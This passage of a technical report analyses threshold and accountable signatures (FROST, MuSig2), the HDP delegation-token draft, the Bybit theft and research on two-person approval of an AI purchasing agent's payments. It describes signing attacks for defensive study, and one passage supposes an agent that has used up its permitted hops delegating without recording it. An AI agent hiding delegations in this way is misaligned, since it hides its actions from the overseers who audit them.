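To compute z, the signer only multiplies s by c and adds r. Shamir's method also recovers s by multiplying and adding. Alice and Ben can therefore each compute a part of z from their own share, and the parts add up to z. In FROST, a program called the coordinator passes messages between them.

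In round one, Alice's device picks two secret nonces, d and e, and sends the coordinator two commitments, D = [d]B and E = [e]B. Ben's device does the same. The commitments don't depend on the payment, so the devices can prepare them in advance.

In round two, the coordinator sends both devices the payment description and the full list of commitments. Each device then computes its signature share, z_i:

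```
ρ_i = hash(PK, message, all commitments, i)   for each signer i
R   = the sum of D_i + [ρ_i]E_i over all signers
c   = hash(R, PK, message)
z_i = d_i + ρ_i·e_i + λ_i·s_i·c
```

Here s_i is the signer's key share and λ_i is the weight from Shamir's method. The coordinator adds the signature shares to get z, and the signature is (R, z). The payment service checks it with the same equation used for one person's signature.

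For a small example, suppose Alice's nonces are 2 and 5, Ben's are 8 and 3, the hashes give ρ = 3 for Alice and ρ = 6 for Ben, and c = 4. With the key shares and weights from before, modulo 11, they get:

```
Alice   2 + 3×5 + 2×10×4     = 97, which becomes 9
Ben     8 + 6×3 + (−1)×2×4   = 18, which becomes 7
z       9 + 7                = 16, which becomes 5
```

A single signer with the whole key, 7, and the combined nonce, 10, would have got the same result, since 10 + 4×7 = 38, which becomes 5. But nobody used the whole key. Alice used her key share, 10, Ben used his, 2, and the coordinator saw only 9 and 7, in which the nonces hide the key shares.

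The factor ρ ties each signature share to one message and one list of commitments. The designers introduced this technique because attackers could forge signatures in some earlier Schnorr threshold schemes. The approvers also have to sign the same message. If Alice's device signs a payment to S-4471 and Ben's signs one to S-4417, their signature shares don't add up to a valid signature. A threshold signature therefore can't combine approvals of two different payments, although a pair of linked HDP tokens can.

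FROST requires more care with nonces than ordinary Ed25519 does. Ed25519 software derives its nonce from the secret key and the message, so it needs no fresh randomness to sign. Connolly and colleagues warn that doing this in a group scheme lets an attacker recover the key. FROST devices therefore need a good source of randomness for every signature, and they must delete each nonce after use. Otherwise, a phone restored from a backup might reuse an old nonce.

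The coordinator needs no secrets. Under a 2-of-3 rule, even a dishonest coordinator working with one dishonest approver can't forge a signature, although the coordinator can refuse to pass messages on. A dishonest approver can spoil a signature by sending a wrong signature share. The coordinator has a public key for each approver's key share, so it can test each signature share against the matching public key to find the wrong one. To blame the right person, it also needs to know who sent each message.

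Connolly and colleagues recommend that applications check what they ask people's devices to sign. The signature is still valid if Ben's phone signs whatever the coordinator sends without showing him anything.

### Who creates the shares

Connolly and colleagues describe how a trusted dealer can create the shares. The dealer picks the secret key, computes the shares, sends each one over a private channel and deletes everything.

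The approvers can check part of the dealer's work. In the example, the dealer would publish [7]B and [3]B, which reveal neither the secret nor the slope. Chitra multiplies the second by her position, 3, and adds the first to get [16]B, which equals [5]B. Her share is 5, so her point is on the same line as everyone else's, provided they all have the same published values. A bad share, whether accidental or deliberate, would fail this check.

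But Chitra can't check that the dealer has deleted the key. A dealer who keeps a copy can sign any payment alone, and nobody can tell that signature from one made by Alice and Ben. So if a company creates the key on an administrator's laptop, the administrator can send $400,000 without any approver.

Distributed key generation removes the dealer. In its simplest form, each approver picks a line of their own and sends the other two their points on it. Everyone then adds up the three numbers they have:

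| Line | Alice's point | Ben's point | Chitra's point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice picks 2 + x | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben picks 1 + 5x | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Chitra picks 4 + 8x | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Sum: 7 + 3x | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The shares are the same as before, but nobody knows the secret, because each approver has seen only one of the three starting numbers, 2, 1 and 4. Each approver can publish B multiplied by their own starting number, and the sum of the results is the group's public key. Practical protocols need further checks, since a dishonest approver could send points that aren't on one line or choose a line after seeing what the others published.

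Distributed key generation is more complicated than using a dealer, but it seems worth the trouble for payments because with a dealer the company would still depend on one person's honesty. With either method, the auditor needs a record of how the company created the key.

### The signature doesn't identify the approvers

Every pair's weights and shares combine to the same secret key, so every pair's signatures verify under the same public key. The R in the signature doesn't identify the signers either, because it comes from fresh random numbers whoever signs. Poelstra (2015) notes in *Efficient Accountable Multisignatures* that signatures from any two groups able to sign are indistinguishable. Without extra knowledge about the key, an auditor can't even distinguish such a signature from one person's ordinary Schnorr signature.

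The auditor can conclude from a valid signature that somebody used at least two key shares, if nobody has a copy of the whole key and the threshold is two. The signature doesn't contain the threshold, so the payments would look the same if a careless administrator had set it to one.

Suppose the $400,000 went to a fraudster and all three approvers deny having signed. If no copy of the full key exists, at least two of the three shares were used, but the auditor can't tell from the signature which ones. If Alice can prove that nobody had access to her share that day, suspicion falls on Ben's and Chitra's shares, but this conclusion depends on her proof.

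The signature also doesn't show whether more than k people signed. Under the company's policy, the first payment to a new supplier needs all three people's approval. FROST lets three people sign with a 2-of-3 key, but the result looks just like a signature by two of them, so the auditor can't tell whether all three approved.

A threshold signature does not name its signers, so for some purposes it is not a sufficient record. The EU's rule on remote biometric identification, for example, requires logs that identify the two people who verified a match, so an organisation would have to store their names separately.

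The coordinator can record who signed, since it selects the signers and receives their signature shares. But the group's signature doesn't protect the coordinator's log, so somebody who controls the coordinator can write "Alice and Chitra" when Alice and Ben signed.

The coordinator might also store the commitments and signature shares, so that an auditor could test each signature share against the public key for that approver's key share. This would detect a log entry in which somebody had only swapped the names, but it wouldn't stop Alice and Ben from framing Chitra. If they pool their key shares, 10 and 2, they know two points on the line and can calculate its height at x = 3, which is Chitra's share, 5. They can then sign as Alice and Chitra, and all the stored values will pass the test. A dealer who kept the shares could do the same.

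Listing the approvers' names in the message they sign doesn't prove who signed it, as Boneh, Partap and Rotem explain in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*. Alice and Ben can put Chitra's name in the message instead of Ben's, and their signature will still be valid, because the group's public key isn't linked to the names.

The company can make the log reliable by having each approver sign their entry with their own ordinary key. The auditor then relies on these separately signed approvals to find out who approved.

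### Schemes that identify the signers

Cryptographers call a threshold scheme accountable if its signatures identify the people who made them and one group of k signers can't frame another. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (Boneh and Komlo, 2022) gives the example of a bank transfer that needs approval from three of five executives. If the transfer turns out to be fraudulent, the bank wants to know which three approved it.

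In the simplest accountable scheme, each approver separately signs the same digest. Boneh and Komlo call this scheme "trivial" but report that people use it widely, for instance in Bitcoin transactions that need several signatures. The total size grows with the number of signers, from 128 bytes for two Ed25519 signatures to 640 bytes for ten.

Multi-signatures can shrink this without losing the names. Micali, Ohta and Reyzin (2001), in *Accountable-Subgroup Multisignatures*, define a scheme in which any subgroup can sign a message together and the signature reveals the members of that subgroup to any verifier. In a simplified version of the Schnorr type, Alice and Ben have their own keys and produce one pair (R, z), along with a list of their names. The verifier adds the public keys of the people on the list and checks:

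```
[z]B = R + [c](PK_Alice + PK_Ben)
```

Here, the names on the list determine which public keys the verifier uses. If Alice and Ben list Chitra instead of Ben, the verifier adds Chitra's public key and the check fails.

The list takes very little space. Two bits can identify any of the three pairs under a 2-of-3 rule, and seven bits can identify any of the 120 groups under a 3-of-10 rule.

But adding public keys introduces a new danger. Ben can wait until Alice has published her key, pick a secret number b, and publish [b]B − PK_Alice as his own key. The two keys then add up to [b]B, and because Ben knows b, he can alone make a signature that appears to come from both of them. A good scheme has to prevent this. Micali and colleagues included key generation in their definition of security, which earlier work on multi-signatures had not done. *Pairing-based Accountable Subgroup Multi-signatures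 with Verifiable Group Setup* (Ağırtaş and Yayla, 2022) requires each key to come with a proof that its owner knows the secret key. Ben couldn't give this proof because he doesn't know the secret key for the public key he published.

A subgroup multi-signature doesn't enforce a minimum number of signers. Alice could sign as a subgroup of one, and the payment service would have to check that enough people signed. But the service can apply any rule to the list of names, such as requiring Ben plus either of the others.

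MuSig2 is a two-round multi-signature scheme for all-of rules, where everyone in the group must sign. Each person creates their own key pair, so there is no dealer. Anyone can combine the public keys into one, and the group produces an ordinary-looking Schnorr signature under the combined key. Before adding the keys, the software multiplies each one by a number that depends on all of them, which prevents Ben's trick.

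Anyone who knows which public keys were combined into a MuSig2 key can identify the signers, because all of them must have taken part. To someone who has only the combined key, the signature looks like one person's. The company could use MuSig2 for its 2-of-3 rule by creating one combined key for each pair, and the key that verifies a signature would then show which pair signed. Three combined keys are easy to manage, but a 3-of-10 rule would need 120.

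Some organisations want names for their own investigators but not for the public. Boneh and Komlo designed a third kind of scheme for them. It has two extra roles:

- The combiner collects the signature shares and produces the finished signature, so it knows who signed.
- The tracer holds a secret tracing key and can identify the signers of any finished signature later.

Everyone else can check that enough people signed, but can't find out who they were or how many the rule requires. In the general construction, the approvers first make an accountable signature. They encrypt it so that only the tracer can read it, and attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the encrypted content is a valid accountable signature without revealing it. Once the tracer decrypts the signature, an auditor can check it and doesn't have to trust the tracer about who signed.

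This general version is slow, so Boneh and Komlo also give two faster Schnorr-type versions. In one of these, a signature for three approvers has 18 values, or about 576 bytes at 32 bytes each, compared with 64 bytes for FROST.

The approvers can't frame an innocent group even if the combiner's secret key leaks. But the company depends on the tracer to cooperate. If the tracer loses the key, nobody can find out who signed, and the scheme becomes an ordinary private one. The tracer can also look up names without good reason. A later proposal, *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses*, criticises the scheme for leaving tracing unrestrained and adds witnesses to the tracing.

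This may be more complex than the company needs for its payments, because it can keep separately signed approvals in its own archive and show them only to the auditor. Private accountability makes more sense where the signature itself has to be public, for example on a blockchain.

### HDP's planned threshold extension

In March, Dalugoda planned to add threshold signatures to the next version of HDP. They would let M of N people approve "without sequential dependency", so Ben's approval would no longer have to wait for Alice's token. By October, Dalugoda wrote only that a future version "may" introduce them.

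The claim is correct, since FROST has no first or second approver. But separately signed approvals, including independent HDP tokens, already have this advantage.

FROST can even make approval take longer. The coordinator has to choose the signers before anyone computes a signature share, because the weights and R depend on who takes part. Suppose it chooses Alice and Ben, and Alice's device sends its signature share at 09:00, but Ben is on a flight. Chitra can replace him, but Alice's signature share can't be combined with hers, because Alice's weight changes from 2 to 7 and the commitments change too. Alice's device has to take part again with fresh nonces, so the payment waits if the device is off. If Alice had signed a separate approval at 09:00, it would count with either colleague's approval.

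The coordinator could instead ask everyone for a decision first and start FROST once two people have agreed. This avoids wasted signature shares, but both devices then have to be online for the second round. Threshold signing lets people approve in any order, but their devices have to work together on each signature.

Another problem is that Dalugoda designed HDP to record who authorised a task, and a FROST signature doesn't show who signed. The October draft mentions "multi-signature primitives using threshold signature schemes", which could mean a scheme that identifies the signers or one that doesn't. HDP would need one that identifies them, or the token would also have to carry the approvers' own signatures.

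An existing program that checks HDP's Ed25519 signatures would also accept one that Alice and Ben made with FROST. But a token has space for only one principal. The issuer also has to use the same key for the root signature and every hop, so if that key were the group's, two approvers would have to cooperate each time one agent handed the task to another. Dalugoda already plans separate keys for agents, which would remove the need for approvers to cooperate at every hop.

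### What threshold signing adds

A better reason to use a threshold signature is that the receiver needs only one public key. Suppose the company's bank accepts payment orders with one signature. If the company splits the signing key, the bank will refuse any order that fewer than two approvers have signed, even though it doesn't know about the 2-of-3 rule. With separate approvals, the bank would need a list of approvers and software to count their signatures.

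This also avoids the counting mistakes in The Update Framework, where one key could count twice. The bank doesn't count anything, and FROST software stops with an error if the same signer number appears twice. But Alice can still sign alone if she has two different shares, one on her laptop and one on her phone, so both devices should hold the same share.

The approvers can also replace their shares without changing the public key. Suppose a thief steals Alice's share this month and Ben's next month. Boneh and colleagues describe a defence called proactive refresh, in which the group changes all the shares at regular intervals. In the small example, the approvers could jointly create the line 4x, which has height 0 at x = 0, and add it to the old line:

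```
Old shares   10   2   5    on the line 7 + 3x
Add           4   8   1    on the line 4x
New shares    3  10   6    on the line 7 + 7x
```

The secret is still 7, so the bank's copy of the public key stays valid. If the thief combines Alice's old share with Ben's new one, the result is 2×10 − 1×10 = 10, which is the wrong key. The devices have to delete the old shares, or the thief could still collect two from the same set.

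The company can't do this with separate keys. A thief who has Alice's ordinary secret key can sign as her until every verifier stops accepting her public key. However, Boneh and colleagues have built accountable schemes that allow a refresh, and they describe these schemes as the first of their kind.

Finally, a threshold signature gives outsiders less information. Boneh and Komlo mention web servers that share a key among several machines. If attackers could see the threshold, they would know how many machines they had to break into. Likewise, a company may not want a supplier or a partner's agent to learn which employees can release large payments.

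In exchange, the rule becomes less flexible. The threshold is set when the dealer or the group creates the shares, so the company needs a second key with a threshold of three for first payments to new suppliers. The signature also can't include a veto, because a rejection adds nothing to it.

The company can record the approvers' names and still use a single key. Alice and Ben can each sign a separate approval of the action digest for the archive, and their devices can then use FROST to sign the payment order for the bank. If the order contains the same digest, the auditor can match the approvals to the order. The separate approvals identify the people, and the threshold signature prevents anyone with only one share from sending the order.

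### Standards and post-quantum schemes

RFC 9591 is a stable public specification but not a standard. A research group associated with the Internet Engineering Task Force published it as an informational document. NIST lists its own notes on threshold versions of EdDSA, the family that includes Ed25519, as a draft from 2022.

NIST is now collecting threshold schemes in a more organised way. Its call for submissions was still a draft throughout 2025. The final text, Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, came out in January 2026. The process has three phases:

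1. Teams present previews of what they intend to submit.
2. They submit full packages, each with a technical specification, open-source code, a report on experiments and notes on patents.
3. NIST and the public analyse the packages.

Only teams that have presented a preview may submit a package. NIST received 26 previews, including FROST, for a workshop in January, 10 more for talks in July, and 24 for talks between 30 September and 13 October 2026. NIST planned to confirm the deadlines for packages only after the last of these talks.

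According to Brandão and Peralta, the analysis will support a report on the submitted schemes, and that report may include recommendations for later processes. The process won't necessarily produce a standard, so a company that wants a NIST-approved threshold scheme for its approvals will have to wait, and nobody can yet say how long.

A large enough quantum computer could compute x from [x]B, and so recover the group's secret key from its public key. Connolly and colleagues state that FROST doesn't aim to resist this attack. Ordinary Ed25519 has the same weakness, so separate Ed25519 approvals are no safer against it.

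NIST has standardised signature schemes that should resist quantum computers, including ML-DSA in 2024. Splitting an ML-DSA key among several people is harder than splitting a Schnorr key. The security of ML-DSA depends on keeping some secret numbers small, and the signer has to test each attempted signature and discard any that might reveal something about the key. Shamir's shares and weights, such as the weights 7 and 5 for Alice and Chitra, can be any size, so the simple addition in FROST doesn't work for ML-DSA.

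NIST's list of previews includes three threshold versions of ML-DSA: Mithril, Quorus and TALUS. PQShield, a company involved in Mithril, gives that preview's full title in *We are speaking at MPTS 2026*, and the title refers to "Secret Sharing with Short Shares". Other teams propose threshold versions of FALCON, another post-quantum scheme, and of signatures built only from hash functions. The teams behind Mithril and TALUS have told NIST that patents may apply. All of these were still previews in October 2026, so a company would take a risk by building its payment approvals on one of them.

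Separate approvals don't have this problem. Alice and Ben can each sign the action digest with an ordinary ML-DSA key, and the auditor counts the approvers as before. The signatures are much larger, at least 2,420 bytes each instead of 64, but the extra size hardly matters for two approvals of a $400,000 payment. HDP tokens can't use ML-DSA yet because the current version accepts only Ed25519.

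## What a signature shows about the person behind it

An auditor who finds valid signatures for Alice and Ben must make three inferences to conclude that two people examined the $400,000 payment and each decided it was right: that Alice and Ben gave the approvals, that they saw the payment they were approving, and that each made an independent judgement. A signature scheme can help with the first inference but does little for the other two.

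### Personal keys and issuer keys

If Alice signs with a personal key on her phone, a valid signature shows that the key was used to sign this approval. The signer might have been Alice, a colleague who knew her PIN, or malicious software on the phone. Still, anyone who wants to fake her approval needs access to a key that she keeps.

In HDP, the issuer signs instead of the person approving. If the issuer is the company's server, for example, Alice logs in and presses "Approve", and the server writes a token that names her and signs it with its own key. The signature shows that somebody used the server's key to record an approval by Alice. To conclude that Alice herself approved, the auditor has to trust the server's login check.

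If the same server issues Ben's token, one key can produce both approvals. An administrator who can use that key and wants to steal $400,000 could do the following:

1. Write token T1, which names Alice and contains the payment, and sign it.
2. Write token T2, which names Ben and has the same session identifier and a parent link to T1, and sign it.
3. Add a record that the link means joint approval, if the same server keeps those records.

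Alice and Ben could both be asleep at the time, and HDP's four checks would still pass, provided the auditor trusts the server's record of what the link means. Independent composition would be no safer if the server also signed the receipt. If Alice and Ben had signed with personal keys, the administrator would have needed both of them.

Dalugoda allows the two tokens to have different issuers but doesn't require it, so the auditor can start by checking whether T1 and T2 verify with the same public key. If they do, one key could have produced both. If they don't, the auditor still has to find out who can use each key. Dalugoda requires issuers to keep secret keys in a secrets manager or dedicated hardware, which makes them hard to copy, but an administrator with permission to request signatures from the hardware can sign without copying the key.

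An HDP issuer can also be a person, so Alice could in principle sign her own tokens. The draft's sample token has a key labelled "alice-signing-key-v1". But the same key must sign every hop, so Alice's phone would have to be reachable whenever one agent handed the task to another. She would also be signing the agents' descriptions of their own work. A company could avoid both problems by adding no hops to Alice's token and recording the agents' work in a separate token.

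Dalugoda leaves all the signing to one issuer mainly because it is simpler. OAuth 1.0, an early standard for letting one program use an account on another, required every client program to sign its requests. Developers found this hard to get right, and OAuth 2.0 dropped the requirement. That difficulty is a reasonable argument against giving every agent a key, but a weaker one against giving keys to three approvers, whose phones can already store passkeys.

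### Recording an approval and giving one

Dalugoda makes a similar point about agents. The issuer's signature on a hop shows that the issuer recorded a delegation to the named agent. It doesn't show that the agent consented to the hop or even knew about it, because the agent signed nothing. He credits this description to Brigitte Qirong LI, who took part in the W3C mailing-list discussion of HDP.

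The same argument applies to Alice, because it depends only on who signed. The issuer's signature on T1 shows that the issuer recorded an approval in her name, not that she gave it.

The gap matters more for approvers than for agents. If a planning agent handed the payment to a second agent, the hop records that correctly whether or not the second agent consented. But if Alice didn't consent, there was no approval to record. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents but describes no equivalent for approvers.

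He sketches putting HDP's content into capability certificates, the signed documents that some systems use to pass on permissions. The approver's request would go into the first certificate signed by either the approver or the agent the approver prompted. A company that wants evidence of Alice's consent should require her own signature, because otherwise the certificate contains only the agent's report of what she asked for.

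*Agent Delegation Receipts* (2026), another Internet-Draft, describes the general problem. A user gives authority to an operator, the company that runs the agent, and the operator turns that authority into instructions for the agent. At each step, the result matches the user's intent only if the intermediary is honest and competent. An HDP issuer is also an intermediary. If Alice signed the action digest herself, an auditor could check her approval without relying on the issuer.

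HDP tokens have an optional field for a credential showing that the approver is human. Dalugoda's examples include a biometric attestation and a CAPTCHA. A solved CAPTCHA is at best evidence that some human was there, and that human could have been the dishonest administrator. Checking the credential during an audit shows only its status at that time, so the company has to keep evidence of any check it made when the issuer created the token.

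Evidence of consent is easier to get from a human than from an agent, since the auditor can ask Alice. But she may have forgotten, or she may deny a genuine approval that turned out badly. With issuer signing, the auditor then has her word against the company's. The company can reduce this problem by notifying Alice of every approval recorded in her name, through a channel the issuer doesn't control. If she has a chance to object the same day and doesn't, her denial six months later is less convincing.

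Whether issuer signing is good enough therefore depends on whom the auditor suspects. It protects the record against later changes by a supplier or an agent, but offers almost no protection if the company itself may have invented the approvals.

### What the signers at Bybit saw

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit suffered a large theft on 21 February 2025 even though several of its own people had signed. It kept a large amount of the currency ether in a cold wallet, which stores cryptocurrency offline. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) report in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that moving the money required at least three signers. They put the loss at more than $1.4 billion and call it the largest cryptocurrency theft on record.

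Bybit's employees thought they were approving a routine transfer. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* relays the account of the chief executive, Ben Zhou, that the approval page displayed a legitimate transaction while the hardware devices storing the signers' keys received different data. The employees actually signed an instruction to replace the program that controlled the wallet with one supplied by the attackers, who could then empty it. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes the change more simply, as a new destination for the money, but also reports that the page showed the destination the employees intended.

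This transaction would have passed if an auditor had run the counting procedure for separately signed approvals. The signatures were valid, came from enough authorised signers, and covered the instruction that ran. An action digest would also have matched, because the attackers changed the instruction before the signers approved it. A digest shows which action was signed, but not what the signers saw on their screens.

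If several people sign an action that none of them agreed to, they have jointly approved it only in the sense that they all signed it. A company surely wants a two-person rule to mean that both people agreed, but an auditor can check from the signatures only that both people signed.

Adding signers wouldn't have helped much if they had all relied on the same page. The hardware device offered another chance to notice the difference, but Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the signers approved without verifying the full details on it. But checking a second device helps only if it displays something a person can understand. If Ben's phone displays "c81e...", he can't tell whether that is the digest of a payment to the right supplier.

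For the purchasing agent, this suggests that the agent's software shouldn't create the approval page. If Ben's phone receives a readable summary and a separate digest, anyone who controls the sender can combine the summary of one payment with the digest of another, and Ben will sign the wrong payment, just as Bybit's signers did. It is safer for the phone to receive the full payment description, display it and compute the digest from it.

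Even an accurate display can mislead people if it relies on looking up a code. Few people remember who supplier S-4471 is, so the phone may look up the code and display "Acme Ltd". If an attacker has changed the bank account in the supplier list, Alice and Ben both see the right name and approve a payment to the wrong account. Including the account number in the signed description would let one of them check it against a number obtained separately from Acme.

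### When two approvers make the same mistake

The usual argument for a second approver comes from engineering. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey explain it with machine components in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. If each component fails one time in ten, two independent components both fail only one time in a hundred. Likewise, if Alice and Ben each independently miss 10% of bad requests, only 1% get past both.

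But suppose that half of each person's misses have a cause that affects both of them, such as a false screen or a convincing forged invoice. Out of 1,000 bad requests, the result is:

```
Both miss because of the shared cause          50
Alice misses for her own reasons               50 of the other 950
Ben misses for his own reasons                 50 of the other 950
Both miss by coincidence      50 × 50 / 950  = about 3
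Both miss in total                             about 53
```

Each person still misses 100 bad requests, but about 53 now get past both of them instead of 10, so the joint miss rate is about 5% rather than 1%.

Adding a third approver may therefore be the wrong use of the company's effort. If Chitra is as good as the others and exposed to the same shared cause, requiring her approval too reduces the number of bad requests that get through from about 53 to about 50, because she catches nearly all of the coincidental misses but none of the shared ones. If the company instead eliminated half of the shared cause (a figure assumed for this example), perhaps by giving Ben a separate source of information, about 28 bad requests would get past Alice and Ben. The false page at Bybit was a shared cause that affected all the signers.

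An AI agent can itself be a shared cause of error if it writes the summary that Alice and Ben both read, because its mistake reaches both of them. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment showing how people can come to rely on this kind of help. Eighty students performed simulated flight tasks, 40 of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told these 40 that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

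The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of them on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid still improved overall performance from about 84 correct responses out of 100 to about 89, because it was usually right. A purchasing agent's summary could likewise help approvers with most payments while making mistakes in the summary harder for them to notice.

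### Experiments on checking in pairs

Two-person checks are common in high-hazard industries, but Watson and Sides argue in *Check Mate* that companies there rely on them more confidently than the evidence justifies. Several experiments have compared people checking in pairs with people checking alone, although none of those below involved approving an AI agent's actions.

In another experiment, Skitka used the same flight tasks to compare 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone. In each pair, the pilot operated the controls and the co-pilot helped monitor events while solving multiplication problems. The aid gave six wrong instructions, and accurate gauges or a map contradicted every one. The students still followed 3.25 of them on average. They also missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. Having a second person made no statistically significant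 difference to either kind of error.

Following a wrong instruction is fairly close to approving an agent's bad request, so the other results are useful too. Neither adding the word "Verify" to every instruction nor telling students that they must verify the instructions had a detectable effect. A "Please check carefully" line on the approval page may therefore achieve very little. Students taught about these specific errors followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but the teaching didn't reduce the number of unannounced events they missed.

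According to Cymek and colleagues, the main result of *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) was also that pairs and individuals did not differ. The article and the NASA report probably describe the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as two independent findings. Cymek and colleagues also point out that the experiment didn't measure how much each person checked. It therefore can't show whether the partners put in less effort or overlooked the same things.

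Their own experiment, published in 2016, did measure this. Thirty-six people, all but one of them students, worked in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. One task was to check an automated system's diagnoses against the raw data, 144 times in about 48 minutes. Some did this alone. Others believed they shared the task with a partner at the next workstation, and that the researchers would evaluate only the team's result. Partition walls hid the other screens, and participants weren't allowed to talk.

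| Who did the checking | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 |
| One person who believed a partner was also checking | 85 |
| Two partners combined, counting a diagnosis if either checked it | 125 |

Psychologists call this reduction in effort social loafing. One explanation is that people work hard on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their effort to matter. If Ben thinks Alice's check will be enough, he has less reason to do his own. The difference also grew during the session, with people working alone checking slightly more over time and people with partners slightly less.

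Cymek and colleagues conclude that the loafing fully cancelled out the benefit of a second person, since the difference between 125 and 112 wasn't statistically significant. This seems too strong, because an experiment with so few participants could easily have missed a real benefit of that size. If both partners had checked as much as the people working alone, and independently of each other, they would have covered about 137 diagnoses between them. This rough estimate, based on averages, suggests that loafing removed about half of the expected gain.

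The automated system in that experiment never made a mistake, so the researchers could measure how much people checked it but not how many errors they missed. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two later experiments that measured both. People who shared the task and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. Even the partners' combined results were no better than one person's.

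Another group also shared the task but expected feedback on their individual performance. They checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, and this time two people did better than one. So the company may be able to keep most of the benefit of a second approver if it tells Alice and Ben how each is doing.

To give this feedback, the company has to know who approved what. Separately signed approvals show this, but a FROST signature doesn't. But knowing the names probably isn't enough, because the participants who checked properly expected somebody to evaluate them, while an approver may assume that nobody will look at the records unless something goes wrong.

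Loafing could also make large groups of approvers counterproductive. Cymek and colleagues cite a theoretical calculation by Sagan in which each additional person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. Two or three people still do better than one, but larger groups eventually do worse. The size at which this happens depends on the assumptions, but the result is another reason not to add an approver after every incident.

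### Seeing the first approval

If Ben can see Alice's approval, he may rely on it. This can be reasonable if she is careful, but her mistake can then cause his. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, take the view that a person's motivation in a system with back-ups depends on how reliable they think its other parts are. On this view, Ben would check least carefully after the colleague he trusts most. He might instead check more carefully, hoping to find something Alice missed.

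Conte and Jacobs studied how a person's position in such a system affects their performance on a routine error check, which is close to the question about Ben. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), also with Cymek as first author, studied people who work with robots. According to Thubron's *Working with robots and AI could lead to human complacency*, the study found that people tend to make less effort when they believe that a teammate, including a robot, has already done most of the work. An approver may react the same way to an agent that has "already checked" the invoice. This is only indirect evidence about Ben, though, because believing that a robot has done the work isn't quite the same as seeing a colleague's approval.

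The company can hide Alice's approval from Ben even if it uses chaining, because only the issuer's server needs her token's identifier. But hiding it won't remove loafing. Participants in the 2016 experiment couldn't see their partners' checks and still did less, because they believed a partner was checking too. The AI Act's requirement that two people verify a match "separately" won't remove loafing either, for the same reason.

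Asking Ben only after Alice has approved causes another problem, even if he doesn't know she has approved. Suppose one request in 100 is bad, and Alice approves every good request and 10% of the bad ones. If the company sends Ben only the requests she approves, about one in 1,000 of those is bad. He may go for months without finding anything wrong, and Cymek and colleagues warn that long experience with a reliable system can make people careless. Sending every request to both approvers at once avoids this, but Ben then has to look at some requests that Alice would have stopped.

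A company can measure these effects by sending both approvers planted bad requests that its payment service will never carry out, and recording their approvals and rejections. If Alice and Ben each miss 10 of 100 planted requests, they would both miss about one of the same requests if they judged independently, and about five with the shared cause in the example. The company could also show Ben Alice's decision on a random half of the requests and compare how many he misses in each half. A hundred requests would give only a rough estimate, but an auditor can't make even a rough estimate from the signatures on genuine payments.

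## Where the approvals are checked before the agent acts

An auditor who finds only Alice's approval for the $400,000 payment can report it, but the money has already gone. To prevent the payment, the enforcement point, here the payment service, must check for two approvals before it sends the order and refuse if either is missing. The agent must also have no other way to pay. If its software has a password for the company's bank account, it can bypass the payment service and its check.

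Recording and enforcement can use the same signatures, but a company can have either without the other. It can enforce its approval rule with a database of unsigned approvals, which leaves the auditor with weak evidence. It can also collect properly signed records without checking them before it pays.

### Why an HDP token may not stop a payment

The October version of HDP puts the protocol entirely on the recording side. Dalugoda's argument has four steps:

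1. If a check can lead a service to refuse an action, it is access control, whatever its designers call it.
2. The service already has its own access control, such as OAuth.
3. A second access control mechanism beside it is a hazard. Attackers get another target, and the existing mechanism may treat the new refusals as faults it wasn't designed to handle.
4. A service must therefore never let an HDP token influence whether it acts.

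The ban covers the token's presence, its contents and the result of verifying it. If Ben's token is missing or its signature fails verification, that is an audit finding, but the payment service must not refuse the payment because of it.

In earlier versions, a service could check before an action whether a token had expired, belonged to the current session, was a replay of an old one or had been revoked. The third version made support for revocation compulsory. Dalugoda removed all this after Alan Karp reviewed that version on the W3C mailing list, and credits Karp with pointing out that such checks amount to a second access control mechanism.

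Dalugoda and Karp already agreed on the general aim. In a March email, Dalugoda (2026) described HDP as strictly a record and left enforcement to other software, such as his company's Helixar 360. In April, Dalugoda (2026) accepted Karp's suggestion that HDP concentrate on audit and notification, but the draft kept its checks until October.

Suppose the company's older software reserves the money for a payment, and a new check then rejects the order because Ben's token has expired. The older software may mistake the rejection for a network failure and retry every minute, or it may leave the money reserved.

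If a payment has to pass both checks, the second can't let through anything that the first refuses. The second check mainly adds a risk of sabotage, because somebody who deletes Ben's token can block a payment that both people approved. It can also make fraud easier if staff rely on it and relax the first check.

The second step of the argument is weaker for joint approval. The payment service's existing access control may check only whether the agent has permission to pay, and not apply the 2-of-3 rule. In that case, the rule would go unenforced without the new check. The company can respect Karp's objection by adding the rule to the service's existing access decision instead of building a separate check. The service would check separately signed approvals, and the company would keep HDP tokens only for the auditor. Each press of "Approve" would then produce two records, which might not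 match unless the token's `intent` also contained the action digest.

Dalugoda gives another reason for keeping records out of the decision. Earlier versions of the text warned that if agents needed a valid chain of hops to act, one that had used up its permitted hops might delegate without recording it. If reaching the limit doesn't block the action, the agent has no reason to hide the delegation. People may behave similarly, since a missing token that holds up an urgent payment gives somebody a reason to create one. But a missing token that blocks nothing may go unnoticed until the audit.

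Karp doesn't object to checking approvals as such. In the April exchange with Dalugoda, he described the "caretaker" pattern, which dates from the 1970s. The agent can access only an intermediary, which forwards approved requests to the real target. The company's payment service can work this way.

### Mandato: permission signed in advance

In *Mandato*, Racioppi (2026) proposes an intermediary for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The tools accept connections only from the intermediary, so the agent can't bypass it.

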